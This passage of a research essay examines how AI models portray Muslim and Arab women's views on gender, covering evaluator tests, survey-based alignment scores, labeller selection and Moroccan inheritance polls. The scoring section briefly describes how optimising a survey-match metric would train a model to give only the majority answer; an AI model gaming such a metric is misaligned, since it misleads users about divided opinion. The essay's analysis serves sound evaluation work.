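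The dominance of English in training data is also documented, at least for some models. Meta reported in 2023 that about 90% of the text used to train its Llama 2 models was English, although many developers now publish much less about their data. This suggests that an AI has learned more from BMMA's English reports than from a sermon in Urdu, or an objection that a woman in Lucknow made in Hindi at a public meeting, but this isn't established for any particular model until someone tests it.

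The claim that funded organisations have an advantage in the training data is also an inference. An organisation with a grant can pay for a survey, a website and someone to answer journalists in English, so its views probably reach the data more often than those of women who meet informally. But a government has more money than any such organisation, and could use it to fill an AI's sources with women who support its position. Whether money favours dissenting or approving women will depend on the country and the subject.

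### Tests an evaluator can run

Since so much of this is inference, evaluators should test directly for the selective use of dissenters. One way is to write two prompts that suggest opposite sympathies but end with the same question, "What do Muslim women in India think of the triple talaq law?" One user begins by complaining about how Muslims treat women, the other about how the government treats Muslims. The AI may address each user's concern differently, but it should tell both users about the same organisations and the same figures.

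A single pair of answers proves little, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the evaluator sends each prompt 50 times, and the Muslim women who opposed prison appear in 40 answers to the user who distrusts the government but in only 15 answers to the user who distrusts Muslims. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only five answers to each prompt, the margin would be more than 50 points, and the same difference could be due to chance.

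In 2001, a journalist preparing an American television programme asked Abu-Lughod, in effect, whether Muslim women believe one thing or another. Abu-Lughod asked whether such questions would make sense with "Christian" or "Jewish" in place of "Muslim". An evaluator can also test an AI by substituting one group for another. About four in five American women who marry men take their husband's surname, for example, and many feminists have objected to the custom. If the AI explains a Cairo woman's headscarf as a sign that she has absorbed her own subordination, but an American bride's new surname as a personal choice, it is applying two standards.

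Narayan made a comparison of this kind in *Dislocating Cultures*. Americans in the 1990s had heard a great deal about dowry murders in India, in which a husband or his family kills a wife over money. Estimates ran to about 5,000 a year. In the United States, which had little more than a quarter of India's population, partners killed about 1,400 women a year, a similar rate. Yet few people attributed the American deaths to American culture.

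An AI's answers about different societies don't have to match. No Western government bars girls from secondary school, so an AI would have to invent a Western equivalent for the sake of balance. But it should treat evidence the same way for each society, and be consistent about whether it names the women it quotes, mentions those who disagree, and looks for causes besides religion.

An AI could pass both tests and still leave out the same half of every critic's views, so the evaluator should also check for omissions. Before reading the AI's answer, the evaluator lists the critic's own stated positions on the subject. For RAWA in October 2001, the list would include its opposition to the Taliban, the bombing and the Northern Alliance, and its call for an uprising. The AI need not repeat the whole list every time. A user who asks about Afghan girls' schools in the 1990s doesn't need RAWA's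 opinion of the former king. But the AI should include any position whose omission would change what the user concludes. A user who asks about support for the war and is told only that RAWA condemned the Taliban will probably conclude that RAWA supported the war.

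## How language models are scored and trained on these judgments

Someone has to read a model's answers to find out whether it quotes critics selectively. Most research on language models' values instead compares the option a model picks in a survey question with the answers people gave, which takes less work.

### The score and what it rewards

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, use a simple formula. For one question in one country, a model's score is

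1 − |model's answer − survey mean| / (highest option − lowest option).

The score is 1 if the model's answer equals the survey mean, and 0 if it is as far away as the scale allows.

Suppose that 15% of people in a country agree that daughters should inherit as much as sons and 85% disagree. If agreeing counts as 1 and disagreeing as 0, the survey mean is 0.15. A model that always disagrees is 0.15 away from the mean and scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. A model that always agrees, as the minority does, is 0.85 away and scores 0.15. A third model agrees in 15% of its replies, so it reproduces the division of opinion exactly. If the researcher scores each reply separately, this model averages 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745.

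| How the model replies | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | 0.85 |
| Gives each answer as often as people do | 0.745 |
| Always gives the dissenters' answer | 0.15 |
| Describes both sides | No score |

The model that always gives the majority's answer scores better than the one that gives each answer in proportion to its support. With two options, this happens whenever opinion is divided unevenly. If the minority's share is *p*, the difference is *p*(1 − 2*p*), which is 0.105 here. Training a model to raise this score would teach it to give the majority's answer every time. Averaging the replies before scoring them removes the problem, because the third model's average reply is 0.15, which earns a perfect score.

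On longer scales, a mean can also hide divisions within a country. If half of a country picks 1 on a four-point scale and the other half picks 4, the mean is 2.5. A model that answers 2 or 3 then scores 0.83, although nobody in the country gave that answer, while a model that answers 1 or 4 scores 0.5. To account for this, Zahraei and colleagues also compare the full spread of a model's answers with the spread in the survey.

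A reply that describes both sides gets no score. "About 85% oppose equal shares, but a women's movement is campaigning for them" is a good answer for most users, but it doesn't pick an option. The researchers sorted the replies with another model, which classified any reply without a scale value as a refusal, just like "I cannot answer this". That is reasonable in an experiment that asks for a number, but a developer who tries to lower a model's refusal rate on this test may train the model to stop giving the answers that best explain a disagreement.

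### Gender equality in 26 models

Zahraei and colleagues tested 26 models on 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, a similar survey of Arab countries. They compared the models' answers with 1.53 million human responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, meaning safety training often targets the topic. Eight of these were about gender equality.

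When the researchers told models in English to imagine being a citizen of one of the countries, the models refused the gender-equality questions 22% of the time, about the average for sensitive questions. Their answers to the rest scored only 0.58, which means they were off by an average of 42% of the scale, or about 1.3 points on a four-point question. A model that always picked the middle of a five-point scale could never score below 0.5. The same models were more accurate on another issue affecting women, scoring 0.84 on three questions about domestic violence. The researchers found nine sensitive questions that models answered freely but inaccurately, most of them about gender equality.

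Whether these misses are errors depends on which of three kinds of prompt the researchers used. "How would an average Jordanian respond?" is a descriptive question, so missing the survey average is a mistake. A prompt that names no country is closer to a request for the model's own view of what is right, and differing from Jordanian opinion doesn't make that view wrong. "Imagine you are Jordanian", the kind of prompt that produced the 0.58, falls in between. A single egalitarian answer is a fair portrayal of some Jordanians, such as a women's rights campaigner in Amman, but the model misrepresents the country if every Jordanian it portrays is a campaigner, or if none is.

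The score ignores the direction of a miss, so it can't show whether the models were too feminist. One question asked whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The Jordanian mean was 3 ("disagree"). A model that played a Jordanian as a stereotypical patriarch would agree, and so would miss that mean too. An evaluator should therefore also report the average difference with its plus or minus sign, separately for each question, because misses in opposite directions cancel out when averaged across questions.

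The models' answers also varied with the language of the prompt. They gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5% of questions in English and 66.5% in Arabic, though survey answers in those countries differ considerably. A Tunisian who asks in Arabic what Tunisians think may therefore be more likely to get a generic Arab answer than a tourist who asks in English. GPT-5 scored highest on the sensitive questions overall, with 0.756 when asked about an average citizen, so newer models may be more accurate.

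### Do less Western answers violate women's rights?

A model that faithfully copies a country's opinions will also copy those that deny women's rights. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They gave World Values Survey questions to five models that are now years out of date and compared the answers with those of people in each country. GPT-3.5's answers were the most Western, and those of BLOOM and Qwen were the least.

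Three of the models then judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. The researchers counted a violation when at least two judges found one.

| Model | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
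| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Under the Universal Declaration, Qwen's and BLOOM's violation rates were 2 to 4 percentage points above GPT-4's. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs rises as models represent more cultures. The table only weakly supports this. GPT-3.5, the most Western model, did about as badly as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and worse than BLOOM under all three regional charters. GPT-4 may have had the fewest violations because it was the most capable of the five, or because its developer had done more safety training. The more Western models also gave sexist answers. Llama-3, like BLOOM, agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man, and GPT-3.5 agreed that avoiding pregnancy is the woman's responsibility.

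The judging is also open to doubt. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM were the judges, and some of the answers they judged were their own, although their verdicts matched a human check of 150 answers 91% of the time. Some of the "violations" were also descriptions rather than opinions. When asked how often the authorities in a country prevent opposition candidates from running, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges recorded a violation of political rights, even though reporting an abuse is not the same as approving of it. By the same reasoning, a judge could mark down a model for correctly reporting that most Tunisians opposed equal inheritance.

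### How much the layout of a question matters

A model's score can also change without any change in its values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 survey questions to five leading models from 2024 and early 2025. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning of a question, yet the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. A researcher who gave two models the same options in opposite orders could therefore mistake the effect of the order for a cultural difference between the models.

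Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that the researchers optimised by computer reduced this to about twice as far. So on these questions, a country's answers were on average closer to those of another country than to those of a model told to answer as its people.

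The answer options also affected the results. Earlier research that forced GPT-4o to choose between two outcomes had found that it valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they offered four options and no neutral one, but when they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. Someone who asks a model to choose between "women should obey their husbands" and "wives owe their husbands nothing" may likewise be measuring the effect of offering only those two answers. Before reporting that a model has sexist or feminist values, an evaluator should reverse the options, reword the question and add a neutral answer. Newer models may be more consistent, but each one needs to be tested.

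### Activists as labellers

Besides training models on surveys, developers pay people to label texts or choose the better of two replies, and then train the models to agree with them. Choosing these labellers again raises the question of whether women's movements or survey majorities should represent a society's gender values.

Activists did the labelling for the Uli project, whose organisers wanted to build a browser tool that hides abusive posts from the person they target. According to *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023), the project began in 2021 with interviews and group discussions with more than 30 activists and researchers on gender and minority rights in South Asia. Twenty people started labelling and 16 finished, all of them women or members of sexual and gender minorities. Most were active in gender and sexual rights work in India, and they had received online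 abuse themselves or worked with people who had. Two co-authors belong to the Bebaak Collective, the Muslim feminist group that opposed prison for triple talaq.

The team collected about 1.3 million tweets from 2018 to 2021 by searching for slurs, for known abusers and for replies to prominent women. They selected just under 8,000 each in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, deliberately including more likely abuse than a random selection would contain. The labellers answered three questions about each tweet:

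- Is it gendered abuse even if it isn't aimed at a woman or another person of a marginalised gender?
- Is it gendered abuse if it is aimed at such a person?
- Is it explicit or aggressive?

The organisers first asked labellers a single question about abuse. They split it in two because the labellers saw each tweet without the surrounding conversation, and each had been imagining a different target.

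Even so, the labellers often disagreed about what counts as abuse, although they were activists from the same broad movement. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the second question it was 0.26 in English, 0.31 in Hindi and 0.41 in Tamil. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.67, and only the Tamil answers about explicit language reached that level. Arora and colleagues published each labeller's answers instead of a single verdict, so other researchers can see the disagreements. But about four in five tweets had only one labeller, so each of those labels may reflect one activist's judgement.

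Some of the labellers were Dalit, Muslim or transgender, but most came from large cities such as Delhi, Bangalore, Pune and Chennai, and a woman in a village may face insults that none of them would recognise. The labels also date from 2022, and slang changes quickly.

These weaknesses matter less for the tool than they would for a survey, because a woman who has received hundreds of threats is better at recognising a veiled one than a random sample of adults, most of whom have never had to. The activists also accepted that the tool would hide some harmless posts, since it hides them only from the person who installs it.

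The same labels could be unfair if used for another purpose. The labelling instructions count "general backlash against feminist principles" as gendered abuse. A woman may well want to hide such posts. But if a social media company deleted every post that matched these labels, it could silence conservative women, such as those who gathered in Jaipur to defend Muslim personal law. A chatbot trained on the labels might treat a polite objection to equal inheritance as hate speech.

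### A wider group of labellers

Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2026) began *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* with a survey of 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov recruited to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests to a chatbot, such as for help with writing or travel, and chose among four replies, three of which expressed different values. For example, a reply to someone grieving might offer the comfort of faith or say that healing takes time.

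People in each of the five countries disagreed widely about which replies they preferred, which is good evidence against treating a country as having one set of values, or expecting Indians to want one kind of answer and Americans another. The 21 models tested did not show this range. In English, they nearly always gave secular replies that stressed self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed. The study provides less evidence about gender. The survey did contrast traditional with progressive gender roles, but the main results concern two of its other three contrasts, which compare religious with secular values and physical and economic security with personal autonomy.

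The same researchers then collected the Community Alignment dataset from a different group of people, 3,603 paid labellers in the five countries, who made 233,319 comparisons. The full group isn't a representative sample, but the researchers also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion divided on them. The Uli dataset allows this for only about a fifth of its tweets.

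Zhang and colleagues also noticed that labellers can choose only from the replies they are shown. If all four replies to a question about marriage assume that spouses should share every decision, a traditional woman cannot register her view, and the developer will wrongly conclude that she agrees with that assumption. When the researchers generated replies in the usual way, only 15% of sets of four contained at least one traditional reply. When they asked the model for four replies "that represent diverse values", 60% did. The same step could help a women's rights movement in a country where a model's usual replies are conservative.

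### Three kinds of pluralism

Once a dataset records disagreement, the developer must decide how the model should handle it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, summarise three answers that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024: distributional, steerable and Overton pluralism.

A distributionally pluralist model gives each answer as often as people in a population give it. In the 2017 Tunisian poll, 67% opposed equal inheritance, so about two-thirds of such a model's replies would oppose it. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey by asking the question many times. Someone in Tunis who asks it once gets one side, chosen by chance, and may mistake it for a reasoned conclusion.

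Steerable pluralism lets someone tell the model which perspective to take. A student preparing for a debate could ask it to argue as a supporter of Ennahda and then as a feminist lawyer. Steering is more worrying when the developer does it. If a model gives the majority's view because a user's internet address is in Tunisia, the 40% of Tunisian women who supported equal shares will get their opponents' opinion, presented as suitable for them.

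Even careful steering can leave out the people a rule affects. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model answers as four imagined people from a country and then moves towards their average. If the four disagree, the model makes less use of further adjustments. On dilemmas about whom a car should spare in a crash, the method brought six of seven models 10 to 24% closer to people's preferences in 20 countries. But the four represent the young, the middle-aged, the old and the country as a whole, and none represents women. In Kuwait, where 83% of men and 43% of women said husbands should have the final say, such a panel could miss the most important disagreement, which is between men and women.

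Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public considers reasonable at a given time. An Overton-pluralist model sets out that range in one reply. This suits a user who asks whether Tunisia's inheritance law is just, because it gives her the arguments and leaves the judgement to her. However, someone has to decide which opinions count as reasonable. If most people in a country decide, the views of its women's rights movement may count as unreasonable, as those of campaigners for women's votes did in much of nineteenth-century Europe. Giving each side a paragraph can also make a view held by 5% of people look as common as one held by 95%, unless the model adds the figures.

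### Copying values as found or setting a floor

A developer may not want a model to adopt certain popular views in any of these ways. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) decided not to filter such views from their data. They built a training set from the answers of 2,000 people, 100 in each of 20 countries, to a survey that combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. A language model turned each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fits the person's values and one that doesn't, producing about 500,000 examples. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains replies that defend this. They state, "We do not impose our values on the dataset", and leave the handling of controversial values to others.

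There is a good case for keeping the sexist answers in the data. Removing them would make a country look more egalitarian than it is and mislead anyone who used the data to study its opinions. A group at an American university would also be deciding which Zimbabwean or Malaysian views were fit to record.

The dataset also turns evidence of what people believe into advice about what someone should do. The respondent ticked a box about men's right to jobs, and a language model then wrote a persuasive argument that the respondent never made, as advice to somebody else. The authors did this on purpose, keeping only beliefs about what people ought to do because these bear on what an AI should recommend. A model trained on the result may tell a woman in Harare to give up a job for her brother because other Zimbabweans think men should come first.

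Agarwal and colleagues trained a small model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and compared the results with a separate study of managers' values. The models' average error fell by between 16% and 28%, but their error on gender egalitarianism hardly changed. The researchers suggest that earlier safety training may have resisted the change. The managers may also have had different views on gender from the people surveyed for the training data, in which case matching those people more closely wouldn't bring a model closer to the managers. Zahraei and colleagues expected that only training data from the region would correct models' gender answers in the Middle East and North Africa. Agarwal and colleagues' result suggests that local data may not be enough, though it comes from other countries.

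Kazeev and Phan object to copying a society's values as they are. They argue that people's preferences often sustain conditions they complain about, such as corruption, and that a model which reproduces every group's usual view of gender roles "gives bias a menu". They want developers to set minimum standards that popular opinion can't lower. Under these standards, a model should be competent, meaning that its help works, but only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Once it meets them, it can adapt to local customs and present the range of reasonable views.

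They chose these four standards because each can be checked against something other than popularity. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, honesty on what the model itself treats as true, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They answer the objection that majorities have more legitimacy than researchers by arguing that a fair procedure can still produce a bad rule, which is close to Walzer's point about votes. They add that a model trained on "people's preferences" reflects the preferences of whichever labellers the developer could afford.

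This floor does not include equality between the sexes, which is a problem for women's rights. Kazeev and Phan say that there is no outside standard for judging views on gender roles. They also say that their floor stops an AI from endorsing domestic violence, but it's hard to see which of the four standards would do so in a country where the law allows a husband to beat his wife. The Taliban's school ban applies predictably to every girl past the sixth grade. In Souad Gharsalli's case, the floor would forbid an AI to help her brother hide the document's contents, but it would not forbid helping him openly persuade her to give up her land.

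A minimum standard of human rights would cover these cases more directly. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on written principles that include such rights, a method known as constitutional AI. Many governments have already accepted such principles in treaties, as Senegal did with the Maputo Protocol. But someone still has to interpret the principles. When two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 answers for violations of the Universal Declaration, they agreed on 88%, and their disagreements were mainly about gender equality and discrimination. A company's interpretation of the text on these subjects will therefore be disputed too.

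Any floor also raises Montanaro's question about who could stop the people who set it. Unlike a developer's staff, the women of Kasserine can't change the rules. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing each version of the floor with its reasons and letting affected communities challenge it. That would be an improvement, although the women with the most at stake may never hear of the document.

Kazeev and Phan argue that a model has no neutral option on such subjects, because it must either go along with a local norm or override it. That is true when the model gives advice, but it can report a norm without doing either. For example, it can tell a user that most Tunisians opposed equal inheritance without recommending that she accept a smaller share. A floor should therefore limit only what a model recommends or helps with, because a model that also softened its account of public opinion would break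 the rule of accuracy. PLURAL's unfiltered survey answers are useful for teaching a model what people think, but the advice written from them is much harder to defend.

### Matching the labellers to the task

A developer who wants a model to predict what share of Tunisians oppose a law should train it on the answers of a representative sample, with women's and men's answers kept separate. Activists are a poor choice for this, however well they know the country. People who have received threats and insults against women are better at labelling them, provided that the developer includes rural and conservative women and doesn't ask the labellers to decide which political opinions are acceptable. A broad group like the one behind Community Alignment is suited to judging whether a reply is clear, tactful and useful to different kinds of people.

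None of these groups is well qualified to label answers about the law, such as what a widow in Tunis can claim from her husband's estate, which takes a lawyer who practises there. For advice to a woman who wants to leave a violent husband, shelter workers and women who have left would be better judges than a thousand people asked which reply sounds more like their country.

Pooling all the labels would waste these differences. If the 16 Uli activists joined the 3,603 Community Alignment labellers and everyone counted equally, the activists would make up 0.4% of the total, and their knowledge of veiled threats would barely affect the average. If the developer gave them enough weight to prevent this, they would also decide how the model talks about marriage and religion. It is better to store each label with the question asked and the labeller's group. A developer can then use the activists'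 labels to detect abuse without using them to estimate public opinion.

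## A worked answer: equal inheritance in Morocco

When a Moroccan dies leaving a son and a daughter, the son inherits twice as much as the daughter. Feminist associations want equal shares, which most Moroccans polled on the question oppose. An AI answering questions about this dispute needs information on the law, the positions of the main organisations and what each poll measured.

### How the law divides an estate

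Morocco's Family Code, or Moudawana, takes its inheritance rules from the Maliki school of Islamic law. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Le système successoral au Maroc*, which presents a survey by two Moroccan associations, explains the two most disputed rules. One gives a daughter half as much as her brother. Suppose a widower whose parents are dead leaves one son, one daughter and 600,000 dirhams after his debts. The son gets 400,000 and the daughter 200,000.

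The other rule, ta'sib, matters most when there is no son. An only daughter has a fixed share of one half, and two or more daughters share two-thirds. The rest goes to the nearest relatives in the male line, such as the dead man's brother or a more distant cousin. In the same example, an only daughter and her uncle would get 300,000 dirhams each. Two daughters and their uncle would get 200,000 each. Sometimes the dead man's full sister may take the remainder alongside his daughters.

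Women don't always inherit less than men. When a person with children dies, for example, that person's mother and father usually receive equal shares. The law also leaves parents some freedom while they are alive, and many families with only daughters use gifts, wills or sham sales to keep the estate from going to uncles and cousins.

The half share comes from an explicit verse of the Qur'an. Ahmed Khamlichi, a Moroccan scholar whom Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung cites, argues that the verse belongs to a time when men supported women financially. Critics of ta'sib say it reflects a tribal society in which male relatives protected the whole clan. Its defenders cite a saying of the Prophet that gives the remainder of an estate to the nearest male relative. A Moroccan can therefore accept the half share as God's command and still regard ta'sib as a rule made by jurists.

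### The associations, the party and the scholars

The demand for equal inheritance predates most of the foreign grants that opponents complain about. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung traces it to the late 1950s and to Akhawat al-Safa, an association that women in a pro-independence party had founded in 1946. *34% of Moroccans Call for Inheritance Law Reform* (Zouiten, 2022) reports that professors, doctors, lawyers and other public figures launched a petition against ta'sib in 2018. King Mohammed VI ordered a revision of the Family Code in September 2023. About thirty feminist associations then asked the commission in charge for new inheritance rules and a ban on polygamy and on the marriage of minors, according to *Moroccan Feminists Push for Family Law Reforms on Marriage, Inheritance*.

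Critics have better grounds for calling the campaign elitist than foreign. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung itself says the seminars on inheritance remain elitist and leave out ordinary citizens. Women's groups also depend on foreign money to reach those citizens. In *Misinformation and Funding Cuts Cloud Morocco's Moudawana Discourse* (Davis, 2026), Stephanie Willman Bordat of the Mobilizing for Rights Association blames the lack of public debate on cuts in American and European funding.

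The Justice and Development Party, an Islamist party that led the government from 2011 to 2021, opposes equal inheritance. *Moroccan Islamist Party Opposes Inheritance Equality in Family Code Reform* quotes its statement that the demand is a "serious novelty" contrary to the convictions of Moroccan Muslim society. The party added that equal shares would shake the family and threaten the country's stability. The polls largely support its claim about people's convictions, but they are no evidence for its prediction about stability. Feminists called the statement intimidation and asked the party to join them in *ijtihad*, fresh reasoning from religious sources. El Yaaqoubi's *How is Morocco Navigating Backlash to Family Law Reform?* reports that the party's leader, Abdelilah Benkirane, threatened a mass protest.

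The Higher Council of Ulema, a body of religious scholars, is the only authority in Morocco that can issue official fatwas. In June 2024 the king asked it to review the proposals that touched on religious texts. Davis reports that it approved several late that year and rejected others as incompatible with those texts. One of the rejected proposals would have abolished ta'sib. Morocco World News reports that the council sent its opinions to the king, who makes the final decision.

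The scholars did accept a way round ta'sib. *What Morocco's Family Law Reform Process Shows About Governance in the Kingdom* (Triche, 2025) describes a proposal to let parents give property to their daughters while they are alive. Such gifts are already legal, but the recipient traditionally has to take possession before the donor dies, which is awkward if the donor lives in the house being given. The scholars were willing to treat legal possession as enough. This would help daughters whose father plans ahead, but not those whose father dies suddenly before making a gift.

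None of this is law yet. In March 2026 Davis described the reform as stalled in parliament, although the government had not published an official draft. Benyahia's *Moudawana : le gouvernement doit établir un calendrier précis de la réforme* (2026) reports that the lawyer Ghizlaine Mamouni has called on the government to set a precise timetable. Hespress' *وهبي* (2026) reports that on 25 November the justice minister, Abdellatif Ouahbi, told a parliamentary committee that the amendments would not touch inheritance, citing the king's principle of not permitting what God has forbidden or forbidding what God has permitted. Some points were still in dispute, and the commission had yet to hear from the head of government, Fatima Zahra Mansouri.

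Ouahbi's statement appears to rule out both equal shares and the abolition of ta'sib. It may leave room for the proposal on gifts, because a gift is transferred before anyone inherits. An AI answering in December 2026 should say that the 2004 Code is still in force, because Davis found false claims online that the reforms had already passed.

### Tracing the figure of 89% of urban women

In October 2024 news sites reported a poll on equal inheritance in Morocco. Barlaman Today wrote that a recent survey by the state statistics office, the HCP, had found 92% of men, 89% of urban women and 82% of rural women opposed. The figures come from *Que pensent les marocains de l'égalité hommes-femmes?* (Yassine and Fassi Fihri, 2024), a two-page note by two HCP researchers that used data from an older survey. In a December 2016 speech, *Intervention de Monsieur Ahmed Lahlimi Alami, Haut Commissaire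 au Plan*, the head of the HCP said the interviews took place from 1 July to 19 August 2016, more than eight years before the news reports.

Barlaman Today also mislabelled two of the figures as opposition among urban and rural women. In the note, 89.2% of all urban residents and 82.8% of all rural residents, men and women, opposed equality. Among all women, opposition was 81.4%. An AI could have caught the mistake, because a national figure for women has to lie between the urban and rural figures, and 81.4% is lower than both numbers in the news report.

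The note does not give separate figures for urban and rural women, but its other numbers limit what those figures could be. They imply that about 62% of the respondents lived in towns. If women made up half of both the urban and the rural respondents, opposition could have been from 78% to 91% among urban women and from 66% to 86% among rural women. Urban women may therefore have been either more or less opposed than rural women.

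### The other polls

The survey that Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung presents had separate questions about each rule. The Association of Moroccan Women for Research and Development and the Moroccan Organisation for Human Rights commissioned interviews with 1,200 adults, half of them women, in late 2019 and early 2020. Both groups favour reform, so they had no motive to exaggerate support for the half share.

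Zouiten's figure of 34% for reform, published in June 2022, probably comes from the same interviews, because Zouiten names the same women's association, although with a different partner, and the survey included a question about revising the rules. Sunergia, a Moroccan market research firm, asked about equal inheritance in polls published in August 2022 and February 2024. *Almost 70% of Moroccans Are Against Gender Equality in Inheritance* (Rahhou, 2022) covers the first, and *L'Economiste-Sunergia/Moudawana reform survey* (Mrabi, 2024) covers the second, which was for the newspaper L'Economiste.

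| Source and date | Subject of the question | Sample | All respondents | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yassine and Fassi Fihri, interviews July–August 2016 | Equal inheritance | National; size not given | 87% against | 81% against |
| Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, interviews 2019–20 | Double share for sons | 1,200 | 82% accept it | 73% accept it |
| Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, interviews 2019–20 | Ta'sib where there are only daughters | 1,200 | 54% accept it | 40% accept it |
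| Zouiten, published June 2022 | Revising the inheritance rules | Probably the same 1,200 | 34% for, 44% against, 22% no opinion | Not given |
| Rahhou, published August 2022 | Equal inheritance | Over 1,000 | 69% against | Unclear |
| Mrabi, published February 2024 | Equal inheritance | Size not given | 24% for, nearly 70% against | 31% for, 62% against |

The table gives only the subject of each question because the reports don't print the exact wording. Even so, the difference in subject explains much of the gap between the 34% who wanted reform and the 24% who wanted equality. A father of two daughters may want to revise the rules so that his brother can't take a third of his estate, yet still believe that sons should get twice as much as daughters.

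People without an opinion account for other differences. In the 2019–20 survey, the answers on the double share add up to 100% with no "don't know" responses, while about 7% of women in the 2024 poll were undecided. Among women who gave an opinion in 2024, 67% opposed equal shares, compared with the 73% who accepted the double share four years earlier. This gap is smaller than the one in the raw figures, and the different questions could explain it.

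An AI should therefore be careful about saying that opposition fell from 87% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. It may have fallen, but a government survey and a commercial poll can differ by that much for other reasons. The two Sunergia polls, from 2022 and 2024, are easier to compare and show almost no change.

Rahhou's breakdown by sex is another figure to leave out. It attributes 74% of the votes against equality to men and 23% to women, which adds up to only 97%. The writer may have confused the share of men who were opposed with men's share of the opponents.

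The result on ta'sib is the most useful for reformers. About 60% of the 600 women surveyed rejected the rule. The margin of error is about 4 points, or 5.5 if clustering doubled the variance, so most Moroccan women probably rejected it. Most men (67%) accepted it, which is why there was a narrow national majority in its favour.

### Is reform an urban women's cause?

The polls found that support for equal inheritance was similar or lower in towns, and lower among the better off. If reform were popular only with educated women in the cities, support should be higher in both groups. In 2016, town dwellers were 6 points more opposed to equal inheritance than rural people. In 2019–20 they were about 3 points more likely to accept the double share, which is within the margin of error, and in 2022 the gap was only one point. In 2024, 31% of rural people and 20% of town dwellers supported equality.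 Mrabi also reports that 78% of the two highest social classes opposed it, compared with 65% of the two lowest.

Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung found a similar pattern by schooling. Among people who had never been to school, 23% rejected the double share, compared with 17% of those with higher education. The report attributes this to religious education in schools, which it says teaches the Maliki rules without other interpretations. That is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. Rural families may also have more direct experience of the rules, since land is often their main wealth.

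These results are evidence against the claim that only privileged city dwellers want equality, but they don't show who runs the associations. They also don't show that rural Morocco is feminist, because most rural people in every one of these polls opposed equal shares or accepted the double share. None of the published results separates urban women from urban men, so an AI has no figure to give a user who asks what urban women think.

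### What developers' rules say about such questions

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say a model should generally answer a moral question by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, without taking a side. They make an exception for clear-cut violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which a model should plainly call wrong. When people hold several views, the model should also make clear how much support each has.

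Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information and use neutral language on contested questions and, by default, not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence applies where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people dislike it. Claude should also avoid flattening the world's diversity. Both companies revise these documents, so an evaluator should check the current version.

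Neither document gives a rule for deciding whose disagreement makes a question contested. Most Moroccans defend the half share for daughters, but most Swedes would probably call it plain discrimination. Morocco's commitments also conflict with each other, since its 2011 constitution provides for equal civil and economic rights for women and men, and Morocco ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1993, but the Family Code keeps the half share. The half share is very different from OpenAI's examples of slavery and genocide, so a model following either document would probably treat it as contested and explain the arguments.

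How to apply the instruction about levels of support depends on the question. An answer about what Moroccans think should give the majority's view first, with its percentage. But an answer about justice should not limit the reformers to a quarter of the space just because a quarter of Moroccans agree with them, since that could leave the user with a poor understanding of their case.

### A student asks what Moroccans think

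A student writing an essay asks, "What do Moroccans think about equal inheritance?" This is a descriptive question, and a good answer could read:

> Most Moroccans oppose equal inheritance. In a poll published in February 2024, nearly 70% were against equal shares for men and women and 24% were in favour. Women were less opposed than men, but 62% were against and 31% in favour. A government survey in 2016 found 87% opposed, though the two surveys may not be comparable. But in a survey from 2019–20, about 60% of women rejected ta'sib, the rule that gives part of an estate to male-line relatives when someone leaves only daughters. Feminist associations are campaigning to change the inheritance rules.

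The answer gives the most recent figure first and separates two rules that a student might confuse. A student who wants more can ask for the table.

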